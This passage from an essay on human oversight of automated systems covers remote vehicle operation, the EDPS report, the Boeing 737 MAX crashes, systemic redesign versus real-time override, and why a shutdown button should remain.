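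BSI Flex 1887, a guide from the UK's national standards body, covers the human factors of remote vehicle operation, where operators assist a vehicle on the road or take over the driving. BSI's summary of the second version lists how to select and train operators, assess and maintain their competence, and design their workstations. These could all affect how often people intervene, but the summary includes nothing on when an operator should hold back. Bogg and Birrell helped create the guide, according to Coventry University. Their findings about passenger stops could be used in a training exercise where new operators watch long stops from beginning to end and see the cars drive off unaided.

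### Real-time override or better design

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects the common assumptions that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations, that people have real authority to overrule them, and that people and machines together do better than either alone. Operators may choose not to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right.

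The paper comes closest to discussing needless intervention when it covers systems that combine human and algorithmic decisions. It cites legal scholars who warn that slow human decisions can hold up a fast algorithm and that human bias can make its results less consistent. Most of its examples concern the opposite problem, where people fail to correct a system that is wrong. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

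The EDPS's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of making overrides harder. Software on the aircraft sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots came to distrust it, but they had too little training and information, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation, which fits poorly with its description of distrustful pilots. Their main difficulty seems to have been regaining control.

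The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, a needless intervention is not effective oversight, even when the supervisor had the authority to make it. A company therefore can't cite a stop button or a large number of overrides as proof that its oversight works.

Some researchers would exercise more of the control through a system's design. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. They also describe a compliance layer, in which someone such as a hospital's compliance officer can require retraining. Herrmann also prefers redesign to constant correction, and cites EU guidelines suggesting that intervening in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable.

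This view is persuasive for recurring problems. If a driverless car gets stuck at the same junction every evening, one correction to its map could replace hundreds of remote interventions. Engineers can study complete recordings at their own pace, while a monitor has to decide within a minute using poor information. Redesign can also reduce needless interventions, for example by adding a message that shows how far a passenger stop has progressed.

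Design works less well for problems nobody has seen before. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when every other assurance has failed, including the designers' belief that they built the system correctly. Better design should make people need the button less often, but it can't justify removing it.

Redesign also depends on knowing which interventions were needed, and supervisors can sometimes test this. In Herrmann's pump example, the operator can ignore a warning and leave the pump running, with a spare ready, to see whether it fails as predicted. If the pump keeps working, the operator has evidence that the warning came too early and can raise the level of pressure fluctuation that triggers it. They can then check whether the new setting would still have caught the real failures in old cases. This kind of test is suitable only when a failure would be cheap and quick to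 repair, so an operator could try it with a pump that has a spare but not with the brakes of a car carrying passengers.
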